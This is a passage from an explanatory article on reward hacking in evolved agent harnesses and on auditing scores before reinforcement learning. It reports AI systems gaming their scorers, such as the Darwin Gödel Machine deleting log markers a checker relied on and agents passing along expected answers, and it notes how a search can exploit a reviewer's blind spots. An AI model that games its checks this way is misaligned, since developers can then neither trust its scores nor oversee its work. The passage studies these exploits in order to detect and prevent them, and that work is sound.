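Agent harnesses are also difficult to review. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved whole harnesses for writing secure software and found that how much two harnesses differ in code barely predicts how much they differ in performance. A reviewer who concentrates on the largest edits could therefore miss a one-line change that relaxes a check. The *Harmony Harness* system also chooses and combines components for each task, so the stored code doesn't show which ones ran.

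Reviewers also need to know how the scorer works. The Darwin Gödel Machine's removal of log markers would look like routine tidying to anyone who didn't know the checker relied on them. Copied answers are easier to recognise. They could appear in *Evo-Bench*, where the proposer can read the expected answers to the validation tasks and pass them to the agent through the harness.

Some systems have a model review the code during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, which evolves programs for problems such as packing circles into a square. After each program is scored, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper doesn't use suspect programs as parents, because an exploit that inflates one program's score could spread through the whole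 population. Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models wrote such exploits more often.

The reliability of these reviewers is uncertain. The reviewer in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* agreed with a person on all eight cases in a test, but a reviewer that agreed only 70% of the time would have about a 6% chance of agreeing on all eight.

A reviewer that rejects candidates during the search becomes part of the fitness score, so the search can exploit its blind spots like those of any other metric. Biddulph and Carroll avoided this by editing the prompts only after the search had ended. A developer who wants a reviewer inside the search can reserve a second reviewer, or a person, to check the final candidate.

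### Testing a score before training on it

Before training a model with reinforcement learning, people can use the same method to check the score they intend to use. They run a prompt search on it with instructions to look for exploits, read the best prompts, repair the flaws and search again. In the study, the prompts point directly to two repairs: removing the hints from the training data for the hinted questions, and showing the word-chain judge only the chain and its phrases.

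Discovering the flaw through training instead took 20 to 160 times as many executor calls as a GEPA search. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites several other projects that look for such flaws in advance, including one that alternates between attacking a benchmark and repairing it.

A prompt search that finds no exploits is weak evidence that the score can't be gamed. Reinforcement learning reached higher scores than any prompt on two of the three tasks, so it may find exploits that a prompt search misses. Results also vary between searches, and a reader of Biddulph's post suggested running several and comparing them.

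If a trained model already exists, its responses can guide the search. Biddulph and Carroll showed the proposer the trained model's answer and score for each question. This raised the average word-chain score by 0.18 but made no statistically significant difference on the other two tasks. Adding the trained model's reasoning did not significantly improve the score on any task. The method could therefore help explain what a model has learned even if its reasoning is unreadable or missing, but only after training.
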